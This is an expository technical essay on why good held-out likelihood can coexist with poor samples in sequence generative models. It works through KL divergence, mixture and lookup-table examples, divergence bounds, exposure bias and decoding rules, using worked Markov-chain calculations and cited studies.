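# Good held-out likelihood, poor samples: how the two come apart in generative models of sequences, and how to detect it

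## What held-out likelihood measures and what samples show

A generative model of sequences is a probability distribution over sequences, together with a procedure that produces new ones. The sequences can be sentences, speech recordings, sensor readings or the entries in a patient's medical record. Developers fit the model to real sequences to approximate the unknown distribution they came from. According to the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a well-fitted distribution makes it possible to generate any number of new data points and to compute how probable any given data point is.

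An evaluator can judge a generative model of sequences in two ways. One is to compute how probable the model makes real sequences that were kept out of training, which gives the held-out likelihood. The other is to let the model generate sequences and examine them. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) described log-likelihood as the default measure. It is appealing because it is a single number and needs no human judge. A model with a good likelihood score can still produce poor samples, although many people take the score as a sign that the samples will be good too.

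### The probability of a whole sequence

Write a sequence of T steps as x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole into one factor per step:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact for every distribution over sequences. *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* (Chung, Kastner and colleagues, 2015) starts from it to model speech with neural networks. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models, where each step is a token (a word or a piece of one).

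A two-state Markov chain is simple enough to work through by hand. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a machine reports once a minute whether it is on or off. It starts in either state with probability 0.5, then each minute stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. The sequence on, on, off has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. Now suppose a model fitted to this machine has the correct starting probabilities but a 0.8 probability of staying and a 0.2 probability of switching. It gives the same sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08.

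When the steps are real numbers, such as voltages, each factor is a probability density, which is probability per unit of the measured quantity. A density can exceed 1, so log-likelihoods of continuous data can be positive.

### Log-likelihood, nats and perplexity

The held-out log-likelihood is the average log of the probability, or density, that a model assigns to real sequences outside its training set. Evaluators use logarithms because a sequence's probability is a product of many factors, which soon becomes tiny, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the same score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Authors usually divide by the number of steps, tokens or bytes, and two scores are comparable only if the divisor is the same.

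The real machine stays in the same state nine times in ten. The on/off model assigns probability 0.8 to this, so the NLL is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. One time in ten the machine switches, which the model gives probability 0.2, for an NLL of −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats. The expected NLL per reading is therefore 0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.362 nats.

Every factor in this calculation conditions on the true earlier values. If the real log has "on" at minute 50, the prediction for minute 51 uses "on", even if the model would have generated something else. This is called scoring on real prefixes, or teacher forcing.

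Researchers who work on text prefer perplexity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines in the usual way as the exponential of the average NLL per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The on/off model has a perplexity of e^0.362, or about 1.44, compared with 2 for fair coin flips.

Theis and colleagues point out that the NLL in bits is also the average number of bits an ideal code built on the model needs to compress discrete data without loss. A code built on the on/off model would compress 100 readings into about 53 bits.

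### Entropy plus divergence

Let p be the true distribution and q the model. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the average splits the expected NLL into two parts:

E[−log q(x)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[log (p(x) / q(x))]

Both averages are over real data x drawn from p. The term E[−log p(x)] is the entropy of the data, H(p), which depends only on the data and is the expected NLL of the true distribution. The term E[log (p(x)/q(x))] is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, KL(p‖q), which is the extra NLL from using q instead of p. So expected NLL equals entropy plus KL divergence.

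For the machine, the entropy per reading is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. The KL divergence per reading is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. Their sum is 0.362 nats, the same as the value computed directly. Over 100 readings, the total NLL is 36.5 nats, of which 3.6 are KL divergence. All of that divergence comes from the last 99 readings, because the model matches the true distribution on the first.

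| | Chance of staying | NLL per reading (nats) | KL per reading (nats) | Perplexity | Average run of one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 1.38 | 10 readings |
| Fitted model | 0.8 | 0.362 | 0.037 | 1.44 | 5 readings |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 2.00 | 2 readings |

KL divergence, −E[log(q/p)], is never negative. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so E[log(q/p)] ≤ log E[q/p]. The average of q/p under p is a sum of model probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and then the samples are perfect. Problems with samples therefore arise in models whose divergence is small but not zero, as it is for every model people use in practice.

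Held-out NLL contains the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), but not the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p). The forward divergence averages over real data and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that really happens, which is why maximum-likelihood training pushes a model to spread its probability over everything in the data. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own samples and is infinite if the model generates something that never happens in reality.

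### The unknown floor

We could split the NLL of 0.362 into an entropy of 0.325 and a divergence of 0.037 because the example specified its true process. Without that, we could still have estimated the entropy from a long enough log by counting how often the machine switches. Counting fails for text because a passage of a few dozen words almost never recurs, so nobody can tabulate what follows it, and the entropy stays unknown. Two models scored on the same data share the same entropy, so the difference between their NLLs is exactly the difference between their divergences, and ranking the models by NLL also ranks them by divergence. But without the entropy, we can't tell how far either model is from the true distribution.

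Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (*Large language models and the entropy of English*, 2025) estimated the uncertainty in English text by measuring the NLL per character of four language models given increasing amounts of preceding text. Claude Shannon had estimated the same uncertainty by having people guess the next letter, and thought it levelled off after about 100 characters. On web text, the four models were still improving slowly at around 10,000 characters. Three of them had nearly the same NLL at long range, which suggests that they were close to the true value, although models of similar design can also share the same errors.

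Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, could place the entropy of recent web text only between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte, and they call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. Their largest models from the open Delphi family, with 9.7 billion parameters each, have an average NLL of 0.446 nats per byte, so the divergence is between 0.11 and 0.19, or from a quarter to more than two fifths of the NLL. Kishino and colleagues use the lowest NLL among many models as a stand-in for the entropy, getting 0.71 bits per byte on a different text collection. They note that this is only an upper bound, which drops whenever someone trains a better model.

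Checking whether a model's stated uncertainty agrees with its actual score does not reveal its distance from the true distribution, as the coin-flip row of the table shows. A model that always gives 50% to "on" is perfectly calibrated, because the machine is on half the time. Its uncertainty (0.693 nats) exactly equals its NLL, yet it captures nothing about the machine beyond that frequency. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about a language model that predicts overall word frequencies and ignores the context.

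### How models generate, and whether they have a likelihood

All this assumes that someone can compute q(x). Whether they can depends on how the model produces its samples.

Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, implement the chain rule directly. The network outputs a distribution for the next element given the earlier ones, and multiplying these factors over a sequence gives its exact likelihood. To generate a sequence, a program draws an element from the distribution, appends it and repeats, so the model conditions on its own output (free-running generation).

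Models with hidden variables first draw those variables from a simple distribution, then draw the data from a distribution that depends on them. The variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) of Chung and colleagues does this at every time step. It draws a hidden variable, generates the next 200 audio samples from it, and updates its memory with both. The likelihood of a real recording is then an integral over all possible values of the hidden variables, which is generally infeasible to compute. One can instead compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), using a second network that approximates the distribution of hidden values given the sequence. The ELBO is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence between this approximation and the true distribution. A tighter bound, IWAE, draws several hidden values and averages their importance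 weights before taking the logarithm. The gap between a bound and the log-likelihood can be sizeable. On one speech dataset, a VRNN had a lower bound of 9,223 and an estimated log-likelihood of about 9,516.

Normalizing flows draw a point from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and pass it through an invertible function. To compute the density of a real sequence, a flow runs the function backwards to find the sequence's starting point, then corrects the simple distribution's density at that point for how much the function stretches or squeezes space there. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) groups flows with autoregressive models as two ways to get an exact likelihood.

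Diffusion models learn to undo a gradual corruption of the data. To generate, they start from pure noise, or for text often from a sequence of blanks, and remove the corruption in many small steps. Computing the likelihood of a text would require summing over all the intermediate paths that could have led to it, which *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes as generally intractable. Researchers therefore report bounds. A lower bound on likelihood is an upper bound on perplexity, so *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) marks its diffusion perplexities with "≤" and lists them beside exact values for autoregressive models.

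There is a way round this for continuous data. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, the probability-flow equation, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. But *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that a single trained network defines two distributions, one for random and one for deterministic generation, each with its own likelihood. The exact likelihood of the deterministic version therefore does not, strictly, describe samples from the random one.

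Generative adversarial networks have no usable likelihood. A generator turns random noise into samples and learns to fool a second network that classifies samples as real or generated. This procedure doesn't compute the probability of a given sequence, so evaluators can only judge the samples.

### What "good samples" can mean

People who call a model's samples good may have any of three properties in mind, and a model can have one without the others.

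Plausibility, or fidelity, is whether each individual sample could have come from the real process. Coverage, or diversity, is whether the samples as a set reach all the variety in the data. A model of the machine that always prints "on" ten times has entirely plausible output, since the real machine does the same in about 19% of ten-minute stretches. But its coverage is very poor, and its forward KL divergence is infinite. Looking at samples is a decent way to judge plausibility but a poor way to judge coverage. Theis and colleagues observe that a person can inspect only a vanishing fraction of all possible images, so a model that produces only a small share of the plausible ones would go unnoticed.

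Automatic metrics for these two properties are unreliable. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, gave the common ones simple tests on artificial data where the right answer was clear, and every metric failed many of them.

The remaining property is that the samples' statistics, such as averages, frequencies, correlations over time and the lengths of runs, match those of the real data. Coverage does not guarantee this, because a model can produce every kind of sequence in the wrong proportions. For time series, matching statistics are often what users need most. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of long synthetic series, uses separate groups of metrics for temporal dependence and coverage, and warns that a series can reproduce the overall distribution of values but get the timing and clustering of extreme events wrong.

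The fitted on/off model fails in this way. Its runs last five readings on average instead of ten, even though every log it generates could be real, it can produce every real log, and it is on half the time, as it should be.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a single transition of the machine, it is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For a log of 100 readings, the event that best separates the machine from the model is "at most 14 switches", which has probability 0.93 under the machine and 0.09 under the model, so the distance is 0.84. If a log is equally likely to be real or generated, someone could identify its source 92% of the time by counting switches, although the machine and the model differ by only 0.037 nats per reading.

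## Why averaging over a long sequence hides bad samples

The fitted on/off model's held-out likelihood is only 0.037 nats per reading worse than the true process's, yet counting switches is enough to distinguish its logs from real ones. A model with a much smaller gap can still produce almost nothing but noise.

### The mixture example

Theis and colleagues show this with an argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take the true distribution, p, and a useless model, n, that generates noise. Build a third model, q, that draws each sequence from p with probability 0.01 and from n with probability 0.99:

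q(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × n(x)

The noise term cannot be negative, so q(x) is never less than 0.01 × p(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log q(x) ≤ −log p(x) + ln 100

and ln 100 is 4.61. On any real sequence, however long, the mixture's NLL is at most 4.61 nats higher than that of the true distribution. Yet 99 of every 100 samples are noise.

The loss in log-likelihood stays the same as sequences get longer, but evaluators divide it by the length. Over 1,000 values, a loss of 4.6 nats comes to 0.0046 nats per value, which would raise a text model's perplexity from 20 to 20.09.

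Let p be the on/off machine, let n be fair coin flips, and let each log have 1,000 readings. The mixture has an NLL of 0.330 nats per reading, compared with 0.325 for the true process and 0.362 for the fitted model. Ranking the two imperfect models by held-out NLL would therefore favor the mixture, even though the fitted model's samples are closer to the true process. Runs in the fitted model's logs average five readings, while runs in nearly all of the mixture's logs average about two.

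For any share w of good samples, not just 1%, the loss in log-likelihood is at most ln(1/w) nats per sequence.

| Share of good samples | Largest loss per sequence (nats) | Per value, 100 values | Per value, 1,000 values | Per value, 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.0069 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 0.023 | 0.0023 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |
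| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.138 | 0.0138 | 0.0014 |

The same calculation can start from the likelihood gap and show how rare good samples could be. If an evaluator treats a gap of 0.01 nats per token as negligible, that is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and a model with that gap could produce only one good sample in 22,000. The fitted on/off model's gap is about 37 nats over 1,000 readings. A mixture with the same score could produce only one good log in about eight quadrillion.

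A model need not be a literal mixture for this to apply. Let S be the set of sequences that can really occur, and q(S) the probability that a sample from the model belongs to it. The forward divergence then splits exactly:

KL(p‖q) = ln(1/q(S)) + KL(p‖q_S)

Here q_S is the model after discarding every sample outside S. *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling* (2026) calls the first term support leakage. This term depends only on how often the model produces impossible sequences, not on how bad they are, so a page of random characters counts the same as a page with one impossible word.

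### What a small divergence guarantees

A small KL divergence does limit how bad samples can be, as long as it is small for the whole sequence. The best-known limit is Pinsker's inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the divergence over a whole sequence is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.1, so a defect that never occurs in real sequences can occur in at most 10% of samples.

For the mixture, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(4.61/2) = 1.52, which rules out nothing because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that the inequality is useless for any divergence above 2 nats. The fitted on/off model's divergence exceeds 2 nats after about 55 readings.

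Canonne recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which always gives a value below 1:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter than Pinsker's once the divergence exceeds 1.594 nats. For the mixture, it limits the total variation distance to √0.99, or about 0.995. The true distance is 0.99 times the distance between p and the noise. Real logs and coin flips hardly overlap, so the distance between p and the noise is nearly 1, and the true distance is about 0.99. The mixture is therefore almost as far from the true distribution as a divergence of 4.61 nats allows.

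The leakage formula also implies that if the divergence is K nats, at least a fraction e^(−K) of the samples are sequences that could really occur. At 4.61 nats, this minimum is 1%.

Real language models diverge too much from the data for these guarantees to be useful. For Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' largest models, the divergence of 0.11 to 0.19 nats per byte adds up to 110 to 190 nats over a 1,000-byte passage. Even at 110 nats, the guarantee is only one possible passage in about 10^48 samples. The models obviously write far better than that, but we know this from their text rather than their NLL.

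### Why forecasts from real prefixes look fine

Held-out likelihood scores each value given the real values before it. The mixture's forecast of the next value is a weighted average of p's forecast and n's forecast, and the weights change as the sequence goes on. They start at 0.01 and 0.99. Real values are usually more probable under p than under n, so each one tends to move weight towards p. Theis and colleagues give the weight on p after a stretch of data x as

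α = σ(ln p(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases.

For the on/off machine, each real reading adds an average of 0.368 nats, the coin flip's KL divergence in the earlier table, to ln p(x) − ln n(x). In a typical log, the two weights are equal after about 13 readings, when this difference reaches ln 99 ≈ 4.60, and p has 99% of the weight after about 25.

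With text this would happen much faster. Suppose the noise draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the true distribution has a perplexity of 20. A typical real token is then 2,500 times as probable under p as under the noise, so one such token turns odds of 99 to 1 against p into about 25 to 1 in its favor.

So the mixture loses nearly all of the 4.61 nats on the first few values, and after that its forecasts nearly match the true distribution's. It would look excellent at predicting the next value, filling gaps, and classifying or continuing real sequences. Theis and colleagues conclude that the mixture could work very well in applications like these.

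Whether the likelihood score is a good guide depends on how the model is used. A hospital that always starts from a real patient's history would lose almost nothing by forecasting with the mixture, but a researcher who asked it for 1,000 synthetic records would get about 990 records of noise. To catch the problem, an evaluator has to generate records from scratch, because even a short real prefix hides it. Sampling from the mixture selects signal or noise once, at the start, unlike sampling from a model that begins well and has a small chance of going wrong at every step.

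### Good samples with a bad score

It is just as easy to build a model with good samples and poor held-out likelihood. A lookup table stores the training sequences and returns one at random, so every sample is a real sequence. But the on/off machine has about 10^141 typical logs of 1,000 readings, and a table of 10,000 logs will almost never contain the next real one. The table gives that log zero probability, so its held-out NLL is infinite. For continuous data, Theis and colleagues put a very narrow Gaussian around each stored item. The samples still look perfect, but the held-out likelihood is very poor.

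They then combine the two arguments by replacing the noise in the mixture with the lookup table, so that 1% of samples come from a good density model and 99% are stored sequences. The NLL is again at most 4.61 nats worse than the good model's, but almost every sample looks real. Two models can therefore have nearly the same held-out likelihood even though one generates mostly noise and the other mostly copies of its training data.

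Some evaluators estimate likelihood from a model's samples by placing a small bump of probability on each one and scoring real data under the result. Models that memorize do very well on this measure, called a Parzen window estimate. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Theis and colleagues built a model that always returns one of 10,000 fixed images. It scored 313 nats, compared with 243 for training images, although its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity.

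### Forward and reverse KL as training aims

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), which is 4.61 nats for the mixture of the on/off machine and coin flips. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is about 505 nats over 1,000 readings, because nearly all the model's samples are sequences of coin flips that the real machine would be extremely unlikely to produce. Training on the reverse divergence would remove the coin flips immediately.

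The reverse divergence has a matching weakness, because missing variety adds little to it, just as noise adds little to the forward divergence. If a model produces only 1% of the real variety, in the right proportions within that 1%, its reverse divergence is ln 100, or 4.61 nats again, and its forward divergence is infinite.

The difference is clear in models with limited flexibility. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data with several clusters. When they minimized the forward divergence, the Gaussian stretched over all the data and put a lot of probability on the empty space around the clusters. When they minimized either of two other measures of distance, it covered only one cluster.

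This also happens with neural networks. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) trained a network by maximum likelihood on simulations of a phase transition in nuclear matter. The network learned both peaks in the data but put too much probability between them. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) tuned an image generator on handwritten digits with several losses. The reverse divergence caused more collapse than the forward one, producing too many 0s or 6s.

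Reverse divergence is also hard to use with only a training set, because computing it requires the true probability of each generated sequence. If the training set's empirical distribution is used as the true distribution, any new sequence has probability zero. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that the divergence is then infinite or undefined for any model that generates something new.

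Training on the forward divergence ensures that a model covers all likely states only if the training data cover them, as *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) notes for models of physical systems. On three test problems in that paper, models trained this way missed whole clusters of likely states, while a standard measure of fit stayed high.

### One network, three training aims

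Comparisons between likelihood-trained and adversarial models usually vary the network design along with the training objective. *Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) separated the two by using a normalizing flow as the generator, which allows exact likelihoods to be computed however the model is trained. The same design was trained by maximum likelihood, adversarially, and with a weighted sum of both losses. One flow design generated handwritten digits (MNIST) and another generated small color photographs (CIFAR-10).

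Their sample scores come from an image classifier. The scores are high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover all the classes. The NLLs for digits are negative because pixel values are continuous here.

| Training | Digits: sample score | Digits: NLL (nats per image) | Photographs: sample score | Photographs: NLL (bits per value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.42 | −3,334.56 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
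| Adversarial | 9.24 | −1,604.09 | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Both | 9.37 | −3,342.95 | 3.90 | 4.21 |

On photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the sample score and more than doubled the NLL, which kept getting worse as adversarial training went on. Grover and colleagues found no sign of memorization, since the NLL was about the same on training and validation images. On digits, the combined loss beat the other two on both measures, so the two aims do not always conflict. On photographs, the combined loss scored between the other two.

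Instead of that compromise, someone could draw 1% of images from the likelihood-trained network and 99% from the adversarial one. By the mixture argument, this would add at most 4.61 nats per image to the likelihood-trained network's NLL, or about 0.002 bits for each of the image's 3,072 values. The mixture's NLL would be at most about 0.002 bits per value above 3.54, far better than the combined network's 4.21, and 99% of the images would come from the network with the highest sample score.

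Grover and colleagues also tried a model similar to the lookup table, with one Gaussian centered on each training image, all the same width. Narrow Gaussians gave excellent sample scores and poor held-out NLL, and wider ones did the opposite. At some widths, this simple model beat the adversarially trained network on both measures. They also compared Parzen-style estimates with the exact likelihoods. On photographs, the estimates ranked the combined network slightly above the likelihood-trained one, while the exact likelihoods gave the reverse order.

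### Is the mixture too contrived to matter?

Nobody would build the mixture on purpose. If the 0.01 were an adjustable parameter, maximum-likelihood training would quickly raise it almost to 1, because p accounts for practically every real sequence. Likelihood and sample quality can also improve together in practice. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better likelihood on small image patches were also better at fooling human observers, although all of those models had the same kind of training.

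But a neural network has no single parameter that sets its share of bad samples. Removing all the noise would raise its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats per sequence, while slightly better forecasts of ordinary values might raise it by hundreds. If the network's capacity is limited, training will tend to use it for the forecasts. The mixture is an extreme case, and the useful question is whether milder versions occur in models that people train.

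In *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening*, Regol and Coates (2024) trained several models on synthetic sequences with a known distribution. In one test, where valid sequences had six letters with no repeats, a normalizing flow and a diffusion model had NLLs of 1.1104 and 1.1111, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 6.3% of the flow's samples were invalid, compared with 1.0% of the diffusion model's. By the leakage formula, a 6.3% share of invalid samples adds only 0.065 nats per sequence to the NLL, which is less than the spread of about 0.12 in the NLL estimates.

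In another test, Regol and Coates corrupted copies of the true distribution by known amounts. NLL ranked a copy at a total variation distance of 0.07 from the true distribution ahead of one at 0.05. Similarly, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image diffusion models with better likelihood often do slightly worse on FID, a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. These discrepancies are small compared with 99% noise, but they make NLL a poor way to choose between good models.

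One could accept all this and still argue that bigger models will fix it. A model with zero divergence produces perfect samples, so the trade-off should shrink as capacity grows. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, argue that likelihood and sample quality conflict only because people hold capacity fixed. Their method trains a generator so that every real example has a sample near it, which amounts to maximum likelihood under certain conditions. It produced reasonable images, though they concede that other methods produced better ones.

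The reply is correct in the limit but doesn't help much with models that fall short of it. One difficulty is that training reduces the divergence from the training set rather than from the true distribution. Li and Malik acknowledge that a model with infinite capacity would memorize its data, which would make it a lookup table again.

The other difficulty is that the divergence must be very close to zero. For Pinsker's inequality to keep the total variation distance below 0.1 on a 1,000-byte passage, the divergence must be below 0.00002 nats per byte. The lower estimate for Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' largest models is about 5,500 times that. If a larger model cut its divergence from 190 nats per passage to 10, a model with that score could still produce only one good passage in 22,000. Nobody could confirm from the NLL alone that a model had reached the target, because the entropy of web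 text is uncertain by about 0.07 nats per byte. Over the passage, that is 74 nats, or 16 times the most that the mixture's noise can add to the passage's NLL.

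## How errors build up when a model continues its own output

The mixture goes wrong only once, before the first value, but a model can also start well and make mistakes later in the sequence. In free-running generation, a mistake at step 50 becomes part of the input to step 51 and every later step. Held-out likelihood includes no steps that follow a model's own mistake, because all its prefixes are real data.

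### The leak example

Suppose a model is perfect except that, at each step, it has a 0.5% chance of entering a bad state that it never leaves, where it produces output that never occurs in real data. On a real sequence, the model gives each value 0.995 times its true probability, because the remaining 0.5% goes to the bad state. This adds −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats per step, to the NLL, which is about a seventh of the fitted on/off model's gap. It would raise a text model's perplexity from 20 to 20.1.

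The chance that a sample is still sound after T steps is 0.995^T, which shrinks quickly.

| Steps generated | Samples that have failed | Share of all generated steps that are bad | Extra NLL on a real sequence of this length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 39% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 92% | 63% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 80% | 5.0 |

Over 1,000 steps, the leaky model's extra NLL is close to the mixture's 4.61 nats, and about one in 150 of its samples is sound, against one in 100 for the mixture. A real prefix fixes the mixture's samples but doesn't lower the leaky model's error rate at later steps. If the leaky model continues a real sequence of 900 steps for another 100, 39% of the continuations fail, the same share as when it generates 100 steps from scratch.

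Short samples can therefore look fine. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of failing at each step, and an evaluator reads 20 samples of 10 steps each. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a failure, and if one does, the evaluator would naturally conclude that the model is about 95% reliable. If the samples were 1,000 steps long, almost all of them would contain a failure, even though the failure rate per step is the same. The fraction of samples that fail is hard to interpret without knowing their length.

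### The exposure-bias explanation

Developers train on real prefixes because this keeps training stable and, with all the prefixes available in advance, lets every step of a sequence run in parallel (*Controllable AI*, 2026). However, the model never trains on continuing from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. One remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually replaces real prefixes with the model's own output as training goes on.

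Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, made the idea precise by borrowing from imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, so they hold no lessons about recovering from situations that only a learner would create. Let ε be the model's average error per step on real prefixes. Over T steps of free-running generation, the total error R then lies within these limits:

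Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes don't affect later steps, and the upper limit applies if each mistake makes every later step wrong. In the leak example, ε is 0.005 if every step in the bad state counts as one error. For 100 steps, the limits are 0.5 and 50, and the expected number of bad steps is about 22. For 10 steps, the expected number is 0.27, so a sample ten times as long contains about 80 times as many errors on average.

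Held-out likelihood cannot show where between these limits a model falls. If the model in the leak example had a 10% chance per step of leaving the bad state, about 4.8% of its output would be bad in the long run, instead of nearly all of it. Its held-out likelihood would not change, because no real sequence passes through the bad state and so the probability of leaving it does not affect the score.

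We therefore need experiments to show whether errors build up in real language models. Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for the true distribution. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens up to a length of 512. Its total error grew faster than linearly with length, and with plain sampling it was 39% above the lower limit. This build-up is mild, since the upper limit for 512 steps is 51,100% above the lower one. The comparison depends on the fine-tuned model assigning accurate probabilities to strange text.

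### Self-recovery

The strongest challenge to the exposure-bias account comes from experiments that swap the prefix. If a model writes badly because it is continuing from its own output, it should write better when given real text. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a Transformer trained on Wikipedia a 20-token prompt, followed by either real text or the model's own continuation, and compared the next 20 tokens. Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by only about 1%. The gap hardly grew as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 100 tokens, although it should grow if errors build up.

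Those scores are crude, so He and colleagues added two other tests. In the first, a 16-layer model served as the true distribution and a 4-layer model learned from its samples. This let them compute how far the small model's next-word probabilities were from the true ones. The error was at most about 3% larger on the small model's own prefixes. In the second, paid raters scored 250 continuations for each type and length of prefix. Continuations of real prefixes scored about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the preceding text, again with no clear trend.

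The model also recovered from damage far worse than its own mistakes. When the words in the prefix were shuffled, its next-word error was nearly 90% larger, but the error shrank as the model kept writing. He et al. suggest that this recovery offsets the harm from exposure bias.

An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), also argues against the theory of exposure bias. Training on real prefixes minimizes the forward KL divergence from the data to the distribution the model samples from, so the objective is not biased. The paper constructs a toy model of two-letter sequences that does get worse on its own output. The model starts with A far too often and predicts the next letter badly after A, so its average error is 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce such a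 model, because a model that predicts badly after A was probably trained on few As and so would not start with A that often.

This is a good argument about prefixes that occur in the data, but it does not cover the leak example. The bad state in that example appears in no training sequence, so training provides no information about how to leave it. Training does discourage entering the bad state, but only weakly, because removing the leak entirely would gain only 0.005 nats per step.

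The experiments are more informative, because they rule out a leak as large as 0.5% in that model. With a leak that large, 39% of the model's own 100-step prefixes would already have failed, and its next-step error on them would be about 79 times as large as on real prefixes. A leak of 0.01%, however, would spoil 1% of samples by step 100, too few for these measurements to detect, but 63% by step 10,000. He et al. also note that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their tests, and that their results cover only open-ended text.

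Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on text written by larger ones, then compared its predictions on its own text and on its teachers' text. It reports that errors accumulated rapidly during generation. The teachers' predictions on the two kinds of text also diverged more as sequences grew longer, so unfamiliar text affects strong models too.

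In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on both real and self-generated histories. The models read a record of two players' rock-paper-scissors game, then continued it for 1,000 rounds. Some players followed simple rules, such as reacting to the opponent's last move. Given the true history and asked only for the next move, DeepSeek Reasoner was right 93% of the time, GPT-5 83%, GPT-5-mini 54% and DeepSeek Chat 53%. The two weaker models were therefore failing at single steps, before errors could build up. Part of the stronger models' remaining difficulty was keeping to the rule over a long game.

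Even so, rule-following slipped a little in the early rounds and then held steady. Recovery is easy in this task because the correct next move depends only on the previous one, so a player can follow the rule again right after a mistake. Recovery is harder in a long proof or a medical record, where an early wrong statement can affect everything that depends on it.

### The decoding rule is part of the sampler

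Generated text depends on the model and on the rule used to choose tokens from its probabilities. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps several partial sequences and looks for one with a high total probability. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

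Held-out likelihood doesn't depend on the decoding rule, but the samples can change greatly with it. Even a perfect model of the on/off machine, with zero divergence, outputs one state forever when decoded greedily, because staying in the same state is always more probable than switching. At a temperature of 0.5 the model does switch, but its runs last 82 readings on average instead of 10.

Decoding can also correct a faulty model's samples. The fitted model, which stays with probability 0.8, produces logs with exactly the right distribution at a temperature of 0.63, although its NLL is still 0.362. Discarding every option with a probability below 1% would fix the leak example. In ordinary text, the same rule would also remove rare words that belong there, so the samples would gain plausibility but lose some coverage.

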